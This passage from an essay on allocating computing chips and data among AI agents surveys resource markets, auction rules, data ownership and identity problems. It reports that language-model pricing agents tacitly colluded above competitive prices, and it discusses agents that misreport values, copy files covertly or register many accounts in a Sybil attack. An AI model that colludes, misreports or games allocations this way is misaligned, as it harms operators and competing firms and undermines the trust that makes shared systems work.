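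Proof of need may be weakened most, because a language model can write a plausible justification in seconds. A panel in a 2025 domain dispute described by WIPO faced a similar problem. It said that AI-generated submissions would get closer scrutiny and were unlikely to inspire confidence unless somebody had carefully checked them. Auctions and posted prices avoid the problem of extra accounts but favour whoever has the most money, which may not be the firm with the most urgent job. A continuing market could allocate chips day to day, but an operator might still want to reserve a minimum for each firm.

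The history of IPv4 addresses shows the danger of permanent grants. If the operator had given each of the first three firms a third of the chips forever, a fourth firm would have had to buy access from one of them, even if most of the chips were idle. Rights that expire limit the damage from a bad initial allocation. A chip slot that lasts ten minutes needs no dispute panel, but an account name or a long reservation might.

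The enforcement in these cases carries over least to AI agents. A domain registry can take a name away from a squatter by changing a database entry, Arbitrum's software delays transactions from anyone who didn't win the auction, and the FCC can fine people who broadcast without a licence. None of these systems depended on claimants choosing to respect each other's possession. The record therefore helps predict how agents would behave on a cluster with an operator, but gives little evidence about whether they would develop such rules on their own.

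IPv4 addresses are a partial exception. A registry records who holds an address, but traffic reaches the holder only because thousands of separately run networks agree to send it there. Holders can also lease addresses without telling the registry, so its record doesn't always show who is using them. AI agents without a common operator might similarly keep a shared list of who holds what, but they would still need a reason to follow it when they could take a resource listed as another agent's.

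## Markets for computing resources among software agents

An auction can decide which agent gets a chip first, but an hour later another agent may need it most. Computer scientists have therefore built markets that reassign computing time repeatedly, some every few seconds. Software enforces the results, as it does on Arbitrum.

### Early computing markets

*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early computer that one person used at a time. People bid by hand for blocks of time, and more important projects got larger budgets. The price followed demand, and the auction avoided the periodic swings in use that were common under monthly schemes. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 1999) reports that users learned to bid properly over time.

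Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs themselves buy and sell computing resources. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek marketplace, machine owners would charge programs for storage and processor time, and the programs would charge whoever used their services. Programmers already wrote software components that couldn't tamper with each other's data, and Miller and Drexler remarked that computer science had in this way "reinvented the notion of property rights". They also noticed that software can make it impossible to break a rule, whereas the law can only penalise people who do. In *Incentive Engineering*, they expected the average price of processor time to settle near the cost of adding processors, since owners could profit by adding more if the price were much higher. They were describing a design and had no working system to measure.

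Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built Spawn, a working market for time on idle office workstations. Each workstation auctioned its next slice of time to programs that submitted sealed bids. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Most of the buyers were large simulations that could spread across many machines, expanding when prices were low and contracting when they were high. Waldspurger and colleagues studied how prices moved and how fairly the system divided time, and found that giving a program more money was an effective way to give it priority.

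The computer scientist Michael Wellman turned such markets into a general method, market-oriented programming. Each agent tells an auctioneer how much it would buy or sell at every price, and the auctioneer looks for prices at which supply equals demand. Wellman and colleagues used the method for problems such as allocating network bandwidth and routing goods.

Ygge and Akkermans tested the approach on a simulated building in which 100 offices competed for cold air. They measured how evenly the offices kept to their target temperatures. An earlier market design did better than separate thermostats but much worse than a central controller with data from the whole building. They then designed a market in Wellman's style that performed as well as the central controller, although each office's agent used only local data. The market's advantage here was that nobody had to collect all the information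 in one place.

*Tycoon* (Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, 2004) describes a market of the same name that sold processor time on 22 computers in California and England. A user deposited money on a computer and chose how many seconds it should last. Every ten seconds, the computer divided its processor time among users in proportion to their rates of spending. In one test, a user rendering film frames realised that the job would finish late and raised their spending rate by cutting the period from 30,000 seconds to 300. About 20 seconds later, the frames began to come out faster. Running a typical task through Tycoon added less than 5% to the computer's workload.

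### Dividing chips in proportion to budgets

Tycoon's rule is a form of proportional share. Suppose the three firms' cluster has 100 chip-hours to sell, and the agents of the drug firm, the studio and the delivery firm bid 60, 30 and 10 credits. The price is then 1 credit per chip-hour, so the agents get 60, 30 and 10 chip-hours. The split changes if the drug firm's agent needs fewer than 60.

| Drug firm's agent | Drug firm gets | Studio gets | Delivery firm gets | Price per chip-hour |
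|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants all it can afford | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Needs only 40 chip-hours | 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Is idle | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0.40 |

A market has an advantage over fixed quotas because no processor sits idle while another agent could use it. Agents can also save credits by waiting. In another Tycoon test, two users had equal funds, but one ran jobs continuously and the other started 400 seconds later. The later user got 75% of the processor time because the continuous user had already spent much of its money.

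This is the same formula as in the contest between two agents with m = 1, except that the seller receives the credits, whereas the hours spent fighting are lost.

Under proportional share, agents have a reason to lie if they only have to state how important their jobs are. Three agents would all claim the maximum, and each would get a third. Lai (2005), in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, simulated ten users sharing one processor under this rule. When everyone claimed the maximum, the system worked well until it got busy, then spent its time on jobs that all missed their deadlines. When users had to pay from a limited income of credits, they saved their credits for valuable jobs, and the system did about as well as if everyone had been honest.

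Agents with budgets can still have reason to misreport how much they value a resource. In Tycoon, a lone bidder gets the whole computer for the smallest possible bid, so an agent's best bid depends on what others bid. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Tycoon therefore isn't strategyproof, meaning that honesty isn't always an agent's best strategy.

### One price for every winner

In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same amount. Suppose there are two slots, and the studio's agent bids 9, the delivery firm's 7 and the drug firm's 4. The studio and the delivery firm each get a slot and pay 4, the highest losing bid.

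If each agent wants only one slot and winners pay the highest losing bid, each does best to bid what the slot is worth to it. The delivery firm's agent, which bid 7, would still pay 4 if it bid 5, and would lose the slot if it bid 3. If the drug firm's agent bid 8, it would win but pay 7 for a slot worth 4 to it. If the operator instead charged the lowest winning bid, which is 7, the delivery firm's agent could save money by bidding just over 4.

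Agents that want several slots also have a reason to ask for fewer. Suppose the studio's agent wants both slots, valuing one at 9 and a second at 7, and its only rival is the drug firm's agent, which values a slot at 4. If the studio's agent bids honestly, it wins both, pays 8 in total and gains 8. If it asks for only one, there are enough slots for both agents and the price falls to zero. It then gains 9, but the second slot goes to the drug firm's agent, which values it less.

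Google experimented with a uniform-price market, which Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) describe in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*. Engineering teams bid for bundles of resources, since processors are of little use without memory in the same place. Software raised the price of anything in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply, which took a few minutes for about 100 bidders and 100 resources. Teams moved from congested clusters to emptier ones, though some paid large premiums to avoid reconfiguring their jobs.

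### Sharing processors and memory without prices

In 2011, the computer scientist Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness, a way to allocate resources without money among users who need different mixtures of them. An agent's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the scheduler tries to give every agent the same fraction of its own dominant resource.

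Suppose a machine has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each studio task needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each drug-firm task needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A studio task uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is the studio's dominant resource. The drug firm's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler runs three studio tasks and two drug-firm tasks at a time, which gives the studio 12 of the 18 GB and the drug firm 6 of the 9 processors. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource, and no processors are left.

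Ghodsi and colleagues proved that in their model, no agent can gain by lying about what its tasks need. For example, if the studio's agent claimed to need 6 GB per task, it would get 13.5 GB but only 2.25 processors, enough for 2.25 tasks instead of three (assuming agents can run fractions of tasks).

The proof doesn't cover agents that open extra accounts. If the scheduler treated the studio as two users, the studio could run about 4.2 tasks, while the drug firm's allocation would fall from 2 tasks to 1.4. If shares were instead proportional to credits, splitting a fixed budget among several accounts wouldn't increase an agent's share. Dominant resource fairness also ignores urgency, so a studio with a deadline tonight gets no more than it would in a quiet week.

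### Why most operators still set quotas

Unlike equal quotas, markets can account for differences in urgency. Suppose a studio and a delivery firm share a cluster with two free chips each night. The studio values a chip at 10 tonight and 1 tomorrow, while the delivery firm values one at 1 tonight and 10 tomorrow. If each gets one chip a night, each receives a total value of 11 over the two nights. If the studio gets both chips tonight and the delivery firm gets both tomorrow, each receives 20.

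Yet operators have usually preferred to allocate resources themselves. In *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, a memo about a shared computer at Stanford, Levinthal (1974) suggested dividing users into a few priority classes as an alternative to a "currency". In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005) explain that early interest in pricing faded because most shared computers had a single owner and cooperative users, so the benefits didn't justify the complexity.

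Bidding is also a burden, because a researcher may know that a job matters without knowing what four hours of processor time are worth a week before a conference deadline. Someone also has to issue the money. Shneidman and colleagues warn that heavy users of a virtual currency can run out, others can hoard it, and newcomers' starting budgets can cause inflation. Real money would avoid some of these problems, but researchers dislike the idea of losing computer time to a richer team.

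Prices can also be too volatile to plan around. More generally, Miller and Drexler argued that negotiating and keeping accounts can cost more than a small transaction is worth. They expected programs to form something like firms, which would trade with each other but direct their own parts without prices.

### A market inside one company

Google now runs a market on a much larger scale, even though it could decide who gets what. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand AI chips among teams that train models. Managers give each business unit a share of total purchasing power, which the unit divides among its teams as credits. An automated bidder turns a team's credits and list of jobs into bids, and the system sets new prices about once a minute.

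Sivan and colleagues compared two pools of the same type of chip, one allocated by the market and the other by fixed quotas. On average, 93% of chips in the market pool were in use, compared with 75% in the quota pool. The share doing priority work was about 87% in the market pool and 42% in the quota pool, where much of the work ran on whatever chips were free. The teams weren't assigned to pools at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

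The market needed many safeguards. Google considered a separate market for each location but combined them because prices would have been too volatile. A job may therefore win chips in the wrong place, and such local shortages occur in about 10% of cases. A team can bid only as much as it could keep paying for two hours. Jobs still get interrupted somewhat more often than under fixed quotas, which is tolerable for training a model but would be worse for a service that customers are using.

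The currency also has a loophole, because a business unit can raise the value of its teams' savings by issuing fewer credits. Suppose a unit has purchasing power of 1,000 an hour and issues 1,000 credits an hour, so each credit is worth 1. If its teams save 5,000 credits and the unit then halves the number it issues, each credit becomes worth 2 and the savings double in value for no good reason. Sivan and colleagues haven't found a fix that is both simple and fair to the teams.

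Google's experience weakens the argument that a single owner has no use for a market, but the owner still decides a great deal. Managers set the budgets, and the market mainly determines when and where teams spend them. Google also still uses quotas for much of its computing.

AI agents might make markets more attractive. Shneidman and colleagues argued in 2005 that simple administration works less well when a system has many self-interested owners and users, as the three firms' cluster does. No manager there can say whether a film or a drug matters more. Agents can also bid at all hours, and even Google's simpler bidding software has removed most of the burden of bidding, since most teams keep its default settings. But an agent still has to learn from its principal what a job is worth. Separate firms also have no common employer to forbid them from disrupting one another, whereas Google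 can forbid its teams from doing so.

Google charges teams only for jobs that run, so a team could drive up everyone else's prices without paying anything by bidding for a huge job that is unlikely ever to start. Charging for reserved chips would discourage this, but teams might then pay for chips they never got to use. People have tried other tricks in earlier markets. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), for example, mentions users who split one bid into several to manipulate an auction.

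### Language models in markets

The rules of a market affect how well language-model agents trade in it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only the rules of exchange. Perfect trading would have produced a total gain of 120 per round. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running ten five-round markets for each model under each rule.

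| Rule of exchange | Average share of possible gains | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed price and software matches them | 88.6% | 64–100% |
| Continuous auction: agents take turns accepting or posting offers | 71.5% | 35–89% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 55–75% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 51–86% |
| Random pairs bargain, with one proposal each | 56.4% | 33–81% |

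The call market did best because agents only had to state a price and the software handled the rest of the trade. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them. The side that made the offers was apparently too generous. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may trade better, but the differences between rules were large even for the same model, with Gemini achieving 100% in the call market and 35% in the continuous auction.

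Central rules also helped in a study without prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents matched job seekers with companies, students with schools, and parents with nurseries. The agents negotiated freely in some runs and submitted ranked lists to a matching procedure in others.

One procedure was deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their favourites, each company or school provisionally keeps those it prefers, and rejected applicants try their next choice. The result is stable if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to their own matches. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation produced them in no more than 60% of trials when applicants could only apply and wait for an answer. It did better when agents could negotiate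 more actively, reaching 99% or 100% in a few settings.

In a computing cluster, only the agents have preferences, so a simpler procedure is more relevant. Agents choose in random order, each taking the best option left. In at least 99% of trials in every setting, no agent could then be made better off without making another worse off. The procedure is a lottery for places in a queue, and like other lotteries it would need a limit of one place per firm.

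Hoshino and colleagues also found that the agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments, which makes a market easier to run. Theory predicts more honesty when lying never helps, but one procedure with that property didn't always produce more honesty than another where lying sometimes helps. An operator can't assume that an agent will stay honest after its developer trains it to win auctions.

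### Agents that keep prices down together

Even a rule that makes honest bidding each agent's best strategy can fail if agents collude against the seller. In the auction for two slots, the studio and the delivery firm pay 4 each because the drug firm's agent also bids. If they paid the drug firm's agent a total of 2 to stay out, the price would fall to zero. They would save 8, for a net gain of 6, and the operator would get nothing. A minimum price would limit the operator's loss.

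Agents may learn to keep bids low without an explicit agreement. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated reinforcement learners in repeated auctions in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). When winners paid their own bids, the learners often settled on bids well below the item's value to them. They didn't do so when winners paid the second-highest bid, as in Spawn. The learners also competed more when they were told afterwards what bid they would have needed to win.

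In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model agents setting prices for competing sellers quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices, and the results extended to auctions. If agents buying time on a computing cluster kept their bids low in the same way, money would shift from the cluster's operator to the firms the agents represent. The chips might still go to the right jobs, but low prices would make them seem less scarce than they were and give the operator less reason to buy more.

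### Where the agents' money comes from

Every market described here gives more to agents with larger budgets. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider giving each user's agent the same starting amount of a virtual currency. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal purchasing power bidding for resources until nobody preferred anyone else's bundle to their own.

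Equal budgets would let each of the three firms show what matters most to it without giving the richest firm an advantage. But the operator would have to issue the budgets per firm, not per agent. If every agent got 100 credits and the studio ran eight agents while the other firms ran one each, the studio could buy 80% of the chips.

The currency would also have to stay separate from ordinary money. Suppose each of the three firms starts with 100 credits and the studio buys another 200. Under proportional share, its part of the cluster rises from a third to 60%. Tomasev and colleagues call an agent economy "permeable" when it is closely connected to the human economy, and expect a permeable one to emerge by default. They argue for designing agent markets deliberately, partly because problems in a permeable market could spread to the wider economy. However, separating the currency would prevent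 a firm with a real emergency from paying for extra chips. Even with equal budgets, some agents may bargain better than others.

Payment systems for agents are mostly developing in ways that connect agents' transactions to the human economy. In x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed "mandates" to record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent pay a shop with a credential that works only at that shop and up to a set amount.

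These protocols make it easier to pay and to show who authorised a payment, but they don't determine which of two agents gets the last available chip. A seller could use them to collect the price set by any of the auctions above. They also don't guarantee delivery. An agent that pays in advance for ten hours of computing and receives only two has the same problem as the reinforcement learners that had to put down their fruit before getting anything in return. Paying for short slices of time, as Spawn's and Tycoon's users did, would limit the loss.

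## Why data and information fit possession rules badly

An hour on a chip goes to one agent and is then gone, whereas a file doesn't get used up. Suppose the delivery firm keeps a year of journey times on the three firms' cluster, and the drug firm's agent could use them to plan shipments of medicines that have to stay cold. Under the Bourgeois rule, the drug firm's agent would leave the file alone and the delivery firm's agent would defend it, just as they might with a chip slot. The rule fails for files in several ways.

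### When the drug firm's agent takes a copy

In the Hawk-Dove game, one party's gain is the other's loss. But if the drug firm's agent copies the journey times, both firms have them. Suppose the file is worth 6 to each firm and they don't compete. The total value is 6 if the agent respects possession and 12 if it copies the file. The delivery firm might lose something, perhaps because a rival courier could get hold of the copy, but the total still rises as long as the loss is less than 6.

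The rule also no longer settles which agent should yield. After the copying, both possess the file, so a Bourgeois agent in either position would defend it. A third agent that finds the file in the drug firm's folder can't tell where it came from. Newman and Smith (2024) point out in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* that examining a copy doesn't reveal whether others exist or who has access to them.

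The threat of a fight is weaker too, because the delivery firm's agent may never notice. With the earlier numbers (a prize of 6 and a loss of 10 for the loser of a fight), challenging a holder that fights back brings −2 on average. If the holder catches only a fraction d of attempts to copy, the copier can expect

6(1 − d) − 2d = 6 − 8d

Copying is worthwhile unless the holder catches more than 75% of attempts. Once the file is copied, the holder can fight back to punish the copier but can't make the file exclusive again.

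Model weights have the same problem, with higher stakes. A possession rule could settle who runs a model on a particular machine, because chips are rival, but it can't settle who has the model.

### Paying for the first copy

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property of knowledge. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, describes two former Du Pont employees who demanded $10 million and threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra. In another case, a firm came under investigation for making replacement turbine blades from General Electric's drawings. Both "thefts" were unusual because the companies could still use their secrets. For rival goods, Romer writes, "possession ensures excludability", but the owner of a design has to lock it away or rely on the law to stop others from using it.

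A company that wants to double its output needs twice as many workers and machines, but it can reuse the same design. If output is F(R, N), where R is the rival inputs (workers and machines) and N is the non-rival ones (the design), then F(2R, N) = 2F(R, N), and improving the design as well would more than double output. This is good for growth but creates a problem for markets, because supplying another user costs almost nothing, and a price equal to that cost would never pay for the design.

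Suppose the journey times cost 80 to collect, and five other firms value them at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10.

| Price per copy | Firms that use the data | Delivery firm's profit | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −80 | 70 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Free copies would do the most good, but the delivery firm would then have no reason to collect the data. At the firm's most profitable price of 30, two firms go without data that would have cost nothing to give them. Arrow (1962) made the same point about inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Property rights reward the inventor, but to the extent that they succeed, people use the information too little. He noted that an ideal socialist economy would separate the inventor's reward from what users pay. A cluster's members could do something similar by jointly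 paying the delivery firm 80 and letting everyone use the file.

### Who should own data about customers?

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask how ownership affects the use of data that customers generate. In their model, each unit a firm sells creates one piece of data, which can improve that firm's product and everyone else's. A firm with L workers and an amount D of data produces

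Y = D^η × L

With η at 0.06, their main assumption, doubling the data raises output by about 4%.

If firms own the data, they use all of it themselves but sell little to others, because a competitor that has it is more likely to replace them. Society loses little when one firm replaces another, so firms withhold more data than they should. If customers own the data, they don't face this risk, so they sell it to many firms until the loss of privacy outweighs the payment. *Consumers should own their data* gives the example of Tesla drivers, who could sell their driving data to Waymo as well as to Tesla, though they would pay more for the car.

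The figures below come from the later version that Jones and Tonetti presented in March 2020. Jones and Tonetti assume that sharing all of people's data with all firms would harm people as much as losing 10% of their consumption, and that this harm rises with the square of the fraction shared. Sharing 59% is therefore as bad as losing 10% × 0.59², or about 3.5%, of consumption.

| Who owns the data | Share that other firms can use | Privacy cost of sharing | Welfare, relative to the best outcome |
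|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best outcome | 66% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Customers | 59% | 3.5% | 99% |
| Firms | 16% | 0.3% | 89% |
| Firms, with sharing banned | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Customer ownership does better in the model because it spreads data more widely, even though it leaves people with less privacy than firm ownership does. Readers can easily miss this loss of privacy because a summary by the American Economic Association (2020) reports that both privacy and sharing suffered when companies owned the data. Firms that own data do ignore customers' wishes about how they use it, but the model divides the resulting harm by the number of firms, so it hardly affects the result.

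The very large harm from banning sharing depends on assuming that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. Jones and Tonetti say their numbers are an illustration and the model may suit a single industry better. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. On the cluster, the film studio would gain little from the drug firm's laboratory results, so a ban on sharing those results would do much less harm.

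Ownership also matters in the model because firms can't commit to leaving data unused once they have it, and customers can't commit to selling to only one firm. If they could, they might reach the same result by bargaining, whoever owned the data at first, as in Coase's argument about radio licences. Software might make some of these commitments possible.

### Arrow's paradox and agents that forget

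Suppose the drug firm's agent wants to buy the journey times but doesn't know whether they cover the right roads. They are worth 40 to the drug firm if they do and nothing if they don't. If the two are equally likely, the agent will pay at most 20. The delivery firm knows that the file covers the right roads, but selling it would cost the firm 25 in lost advantage over other couriers. It therefore won't sell for 20, even though the sale would produce a net gain of 15. The agent could check the file first, but then it would already have the information and no reason to pay.

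Arrow's information paradox is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Arrow thought the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information, but doubted that any law could fully achieve this. Unlike a person, a software agent might be able to unlearn a secret after inspecting it.

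In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated a marketplace in which agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. Sellers' agents sent the full text of each passage with its price. The buyer's agent read it, decided whether to buy, and lost all memory of whatever it turned down. When GPT-4 could inspect the passages, it bought only the most relevant one 17% more often than when it saw just the titles. For the older GPT-3.5, the increase was 5%. In a larger test with Llama 2, inspection led to better answers for the same money. Without inspection, spending more than about $50 improved the answers little.

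These models are old, and newer ones would presumably judge passages better. Making the agent forget is the harder problem. Rahaman and colleagues' marketplace controlled the buyers' memories, so the experiment didn't test whether a seller could trust a buyer running on someone else's computer.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse a game in which a buyer commits to forgetting the information it sees if it doesn't buy, and the seller can observe this commitment. The seller then reveals the information, and the buyer either pays and keeps it or refuses and forgets it. The seller can safely reveal the information because the buyer can no longer keep it for free by refusing.

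An ordinary agent could cheat by keeping a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun's remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Outsiders can also verify which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes replacing non-disclosure agreements by running the buyer's and seller's agents in such an environment. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the information and the payment together.

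Researchers have extracted secrets from the hardware by measuring things like memory access patterns. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a security threshold in the NDAI scheme. Inventions worth less than the threshold are fully protected, but sellers of more valuable ones do better to reveal only part of them. The weights of a leading model are probably above the threshold, since they are valuable enough to justify a very expensive attack.

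*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) raises another problem. An agent can read a file and still misjudge it because it lacks related facts. The journey times might look excellent to an agent that doesn't know half the vans had faulty clocks. The paper's remedy is a recursive form of inspection.

Sometimes the decision itself reveals the secret. If the drug firm would buy a rival's trial results only if the trial had failed, the firm can infer from its agent's refusal that the trial succeeded, even if the agent forgets everything it read. Forgetting works best for long, detailed information that a yes or no can't summarise. It also doesn't restrict what a buyer does with the information after paying, and Arrow observed that using information productively tends to reveal at least part of it.

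### Secrets are rival

The main argument for exclusion so far has been that somebody has to pay for collecting data. But people may also want to exclude others because they value being the only ones who know something. Two firms can know the same formula, but then neither has it exclusively. If one agent learns another's password, the password still works but no longer keeps the first agent out.

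The journey times might also include customers' names and addresses. Copying them could harm those customers, who aren't parties to any dispute between the agents and wouldn't benefit if the delivery firm sold the file at a good price. For model weights, the concern is partly security, because someone with a copy could remove the model's safeguards and the developer would have no way to recall the copy. In all these cases, the earlier calculation in which copying raised the total from 6 to 12 would leave out the main harm.

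A possession rule also fits these interests badly. It protects what the drug firm's agent holds, whether that is a chip or patient records, but the patients may want that agent's access restricted too.

### When a file counts as a thing

Newman and Smith consider how far property law should cover data and information. They argue that possession of a physical object continues after the possessor lets go of it, as with a car left at an airport. This works because other people can see that the car probably belongs to someone and can easily follow the duty to leave it alone.

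They distinguish a file, meaning a particular body of information, from its instances, the physical copies. On their account, anyone with ready access to at least one instance possesses the file. Copying a file therefore doesn't dispossess anyone, but deleting the last instance does. They suggest that conversion, the legal wrong of taking over someone's property so completely that the taker may have to pay its full value, might cover cases where someone knowingly denies the holder all access.

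Some courts have drawn a similar line. A New York court found conversion where someone had copied a file and then deleted the original, which had been the only copy. An Arizona court found no conversion where someone had only copied a customer list. If the drug firm's agent deliberately locked the studio out of its only copy of a film, that would resemble the New York case, but if the agent only copied the film, the studio would have to rely on copyright.

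Newman and Smith worry that a broader definition would in effect create intellectual property without the limits that copyright law sets. People could also break the law just by handling a file whose history they couldn't have known. Under their narrow rule, a firm whose agent leaked a trade secret would have to rely on other areas of law, such as trade secrecy and contract.

### Making a digital token rival

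Some digital things do behave like physical objects. Only one party can control a domain name because the registry lists one holder and internet traffic follows the list. A shared ledger can also limit control of a digital coin to one party.

If a coin were just a file, the studio's agent could send copies of it to both the drug firm and the delivery firm, which is called double spending. On a blockchain, the agent signs an instruction to transfer the coin. If it signs two conflicting instructions, the network puts them in order, accepts the first and rejects the second because the studio no longer has the coin. The agents can copy the ledger freely, but the current version lists only one holder for the coin. Someone who controls enough of the network's computing power may still be able to rewrite recent entries.

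Attaching a token to data makes only the token's ledger entry rival. Newman and Smith note that a non-fungible token, a unique entry that often represents a digital image, gives its owner no control over how others use the image. Likewise, a token representing the journey times wouldn't stop anyone from copying them. The token could serve as a permit, however, if the file stayed on a server that answered queries only from the token's current holder.

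### Notices, tolls and licences

Most data on the web has no such server in front of it. Websites have long used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, to stay away from certain parts of a site. Crawlers can ignore the file, and Koster and colleagues (2022) warn in the standard *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that it is no substitute for security measures. Like the coat on the cinema seat, it works only if others respect it, but a crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary visitor, so the site may never find out who ignored the file.

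Some sites now charge crawlers instead. Under Pay per Crawl, which the internet company Cloudflare launched as a test in 2025, a site can set a price that a crawler must pay to get a page. This makes access excludable if the site can recognise crawlers and block those that don't pay. But a crawler generally has to pay before it sees the page, so Arrow's paradox remains. Charging per visit also doesn't distinguish a crawler that answers one person's question from one that collects the page to train a model used by millions.

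A licence can make that distinction by allowing some uses and forbidding others. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If the drug firm licenses the journey times and a fourth firm's agent then copies them, the delivery firm has no contract with the fourth firm.

The 2026 dispute over distillation shows that some of these conflicts have little to do with possession. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The weaker model's developer has no access to the stronger model's weights and may pay for every answer. American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. The technique is standard in machine learning and isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

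The American developers have a real complaint, because they pay to develop the first model and competitors can reproduce some of its abilities for much less. How much they lose is hard to tell, since a competitor's progress also depends on its own research, data and chips. But cheaper models benefit many users, much as free copies of the journey times would. AI developers also trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing from the internet, which led publishers to put up more barriers, as Rahaman and colleagues mention. A rule that treated learning from someone's outputs as a kind of theft could be hard to confine to other AI companies.

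### Rules about use

Newman and Smith describe information as a "fluid" resource because it is hard to divide into separate things and several people can often use it without conflict. When their uses conflict, the law tends to regulate particular uses instead of giving one party control of every use. Agents could do the same, with a different rule for each interest that copying or access might harm.

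| Interest | What harms it | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to use one's own file | Deleting or locking the last copy | A possession rule |
| Keeping a website running | Too many requests at once | Access terms, such as a limit per hour |
| Recovering the cost of producing data | Copying without payment | Payment for use, or shared funding |
| Credit, and knowing where data came from | Copying without naming the source | Attribution |
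| Secrecy, privacy or security | Any unauthorised disclosure | Limits on who may see it, copy it or pass it on |

Possession still matters in the first row, and website access resembles chip time because a server can answer only so many requests. The other rules require someone to trace what agents do with information, which is often difficult. Suppose a copy is worth 6 to an agent and the owner discovers 10% of unauthorised copying. If an agent that gets caught loses the benefit, copying is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds 54. Another agent could rarely impose a penalty that large by cancelling a few jobs. A contract could set such a penalty, but it would deter copying only if the agent's principal had to pay.

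## Who the holder is when agents are copied, owned or abandoned

A penalty reaches a principal only if someone can work out whose agent broke the rule. Similarly, other agents can respect a holder's claim tomorrow only if they can recognise the holder as the same party. This is seldom a problem with people, because each person has one body. Agents can be harder to keep track of, as four cases on the three firms' cluster show.

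Suppose the drug firm's agent has long used chips 1 to 32, and the firm starts a thousand copies of it for a large screening job. The copies all have the same memories of running jobs there, so if the chips belong to the agent, a thousand copies now have equally good claims to them. If the chips belong to the firm, copying the agent doesn't change who owns them, and the firm can decide which copies run where.

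Retraining an agent may change its behaviour even though its name stays the same. If the studio's agent borrows 500 credits from the delivery firm and the studio then retrains it, the delivery firm still wants its money back, so the debt should survive. Trust should not carry over automatically, because the old version's habit of leaving occupied slots alone may be poor evidence of what the new one will do.

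The delivery firm might then go bankrupt while its agent keeps planning routes for paying customers on prepaid chip time. The agent still has the password to the account, but the firm's creditors normally have a claim to the money in it.

Finally, the studio's agent might avoid repaying the 500 credits by sending all its money to a second agent, which divides it among five more. A public ledger would show every transfer but not whether the seven accounts belong to seven firms or one.

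All four cases are easier if the holder is the principal rather than the agent, but someone then has to identify the principal.

### A thousand agents and 96 chips

Suppose the operator gives every agent an equal share of the cluster's 96 chips. With one agent per firm, each of the three firms gets 32. If the studio registers nine more agents, it gets 80 chips and the other two firms get 8 each. With a thousand agents, it gets 95.8 chips, and the others get about a tenth of a chip each. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many parties.

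The other firms can do the same. If a chip is worth 1 credit a night and registering an agent for the night costs 1 credit, the arithmetic is the same as in the race for a single slot. Each firm registers about 21 agents. They get 32 chips each, as they would have with one agent each, but together they spend about 64 credits to divide chips worth 96. Cutting the fee to 0.01 credits wouldn't help, because each firm would then register over 2,000 agents.

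The operator could instead give each principal 32 chips, however many agents it runs. This is easy on a small cluster where the operator has a contract with each firm. On a large public platform, the studio could set up nine shell companies and get 80 chips again.

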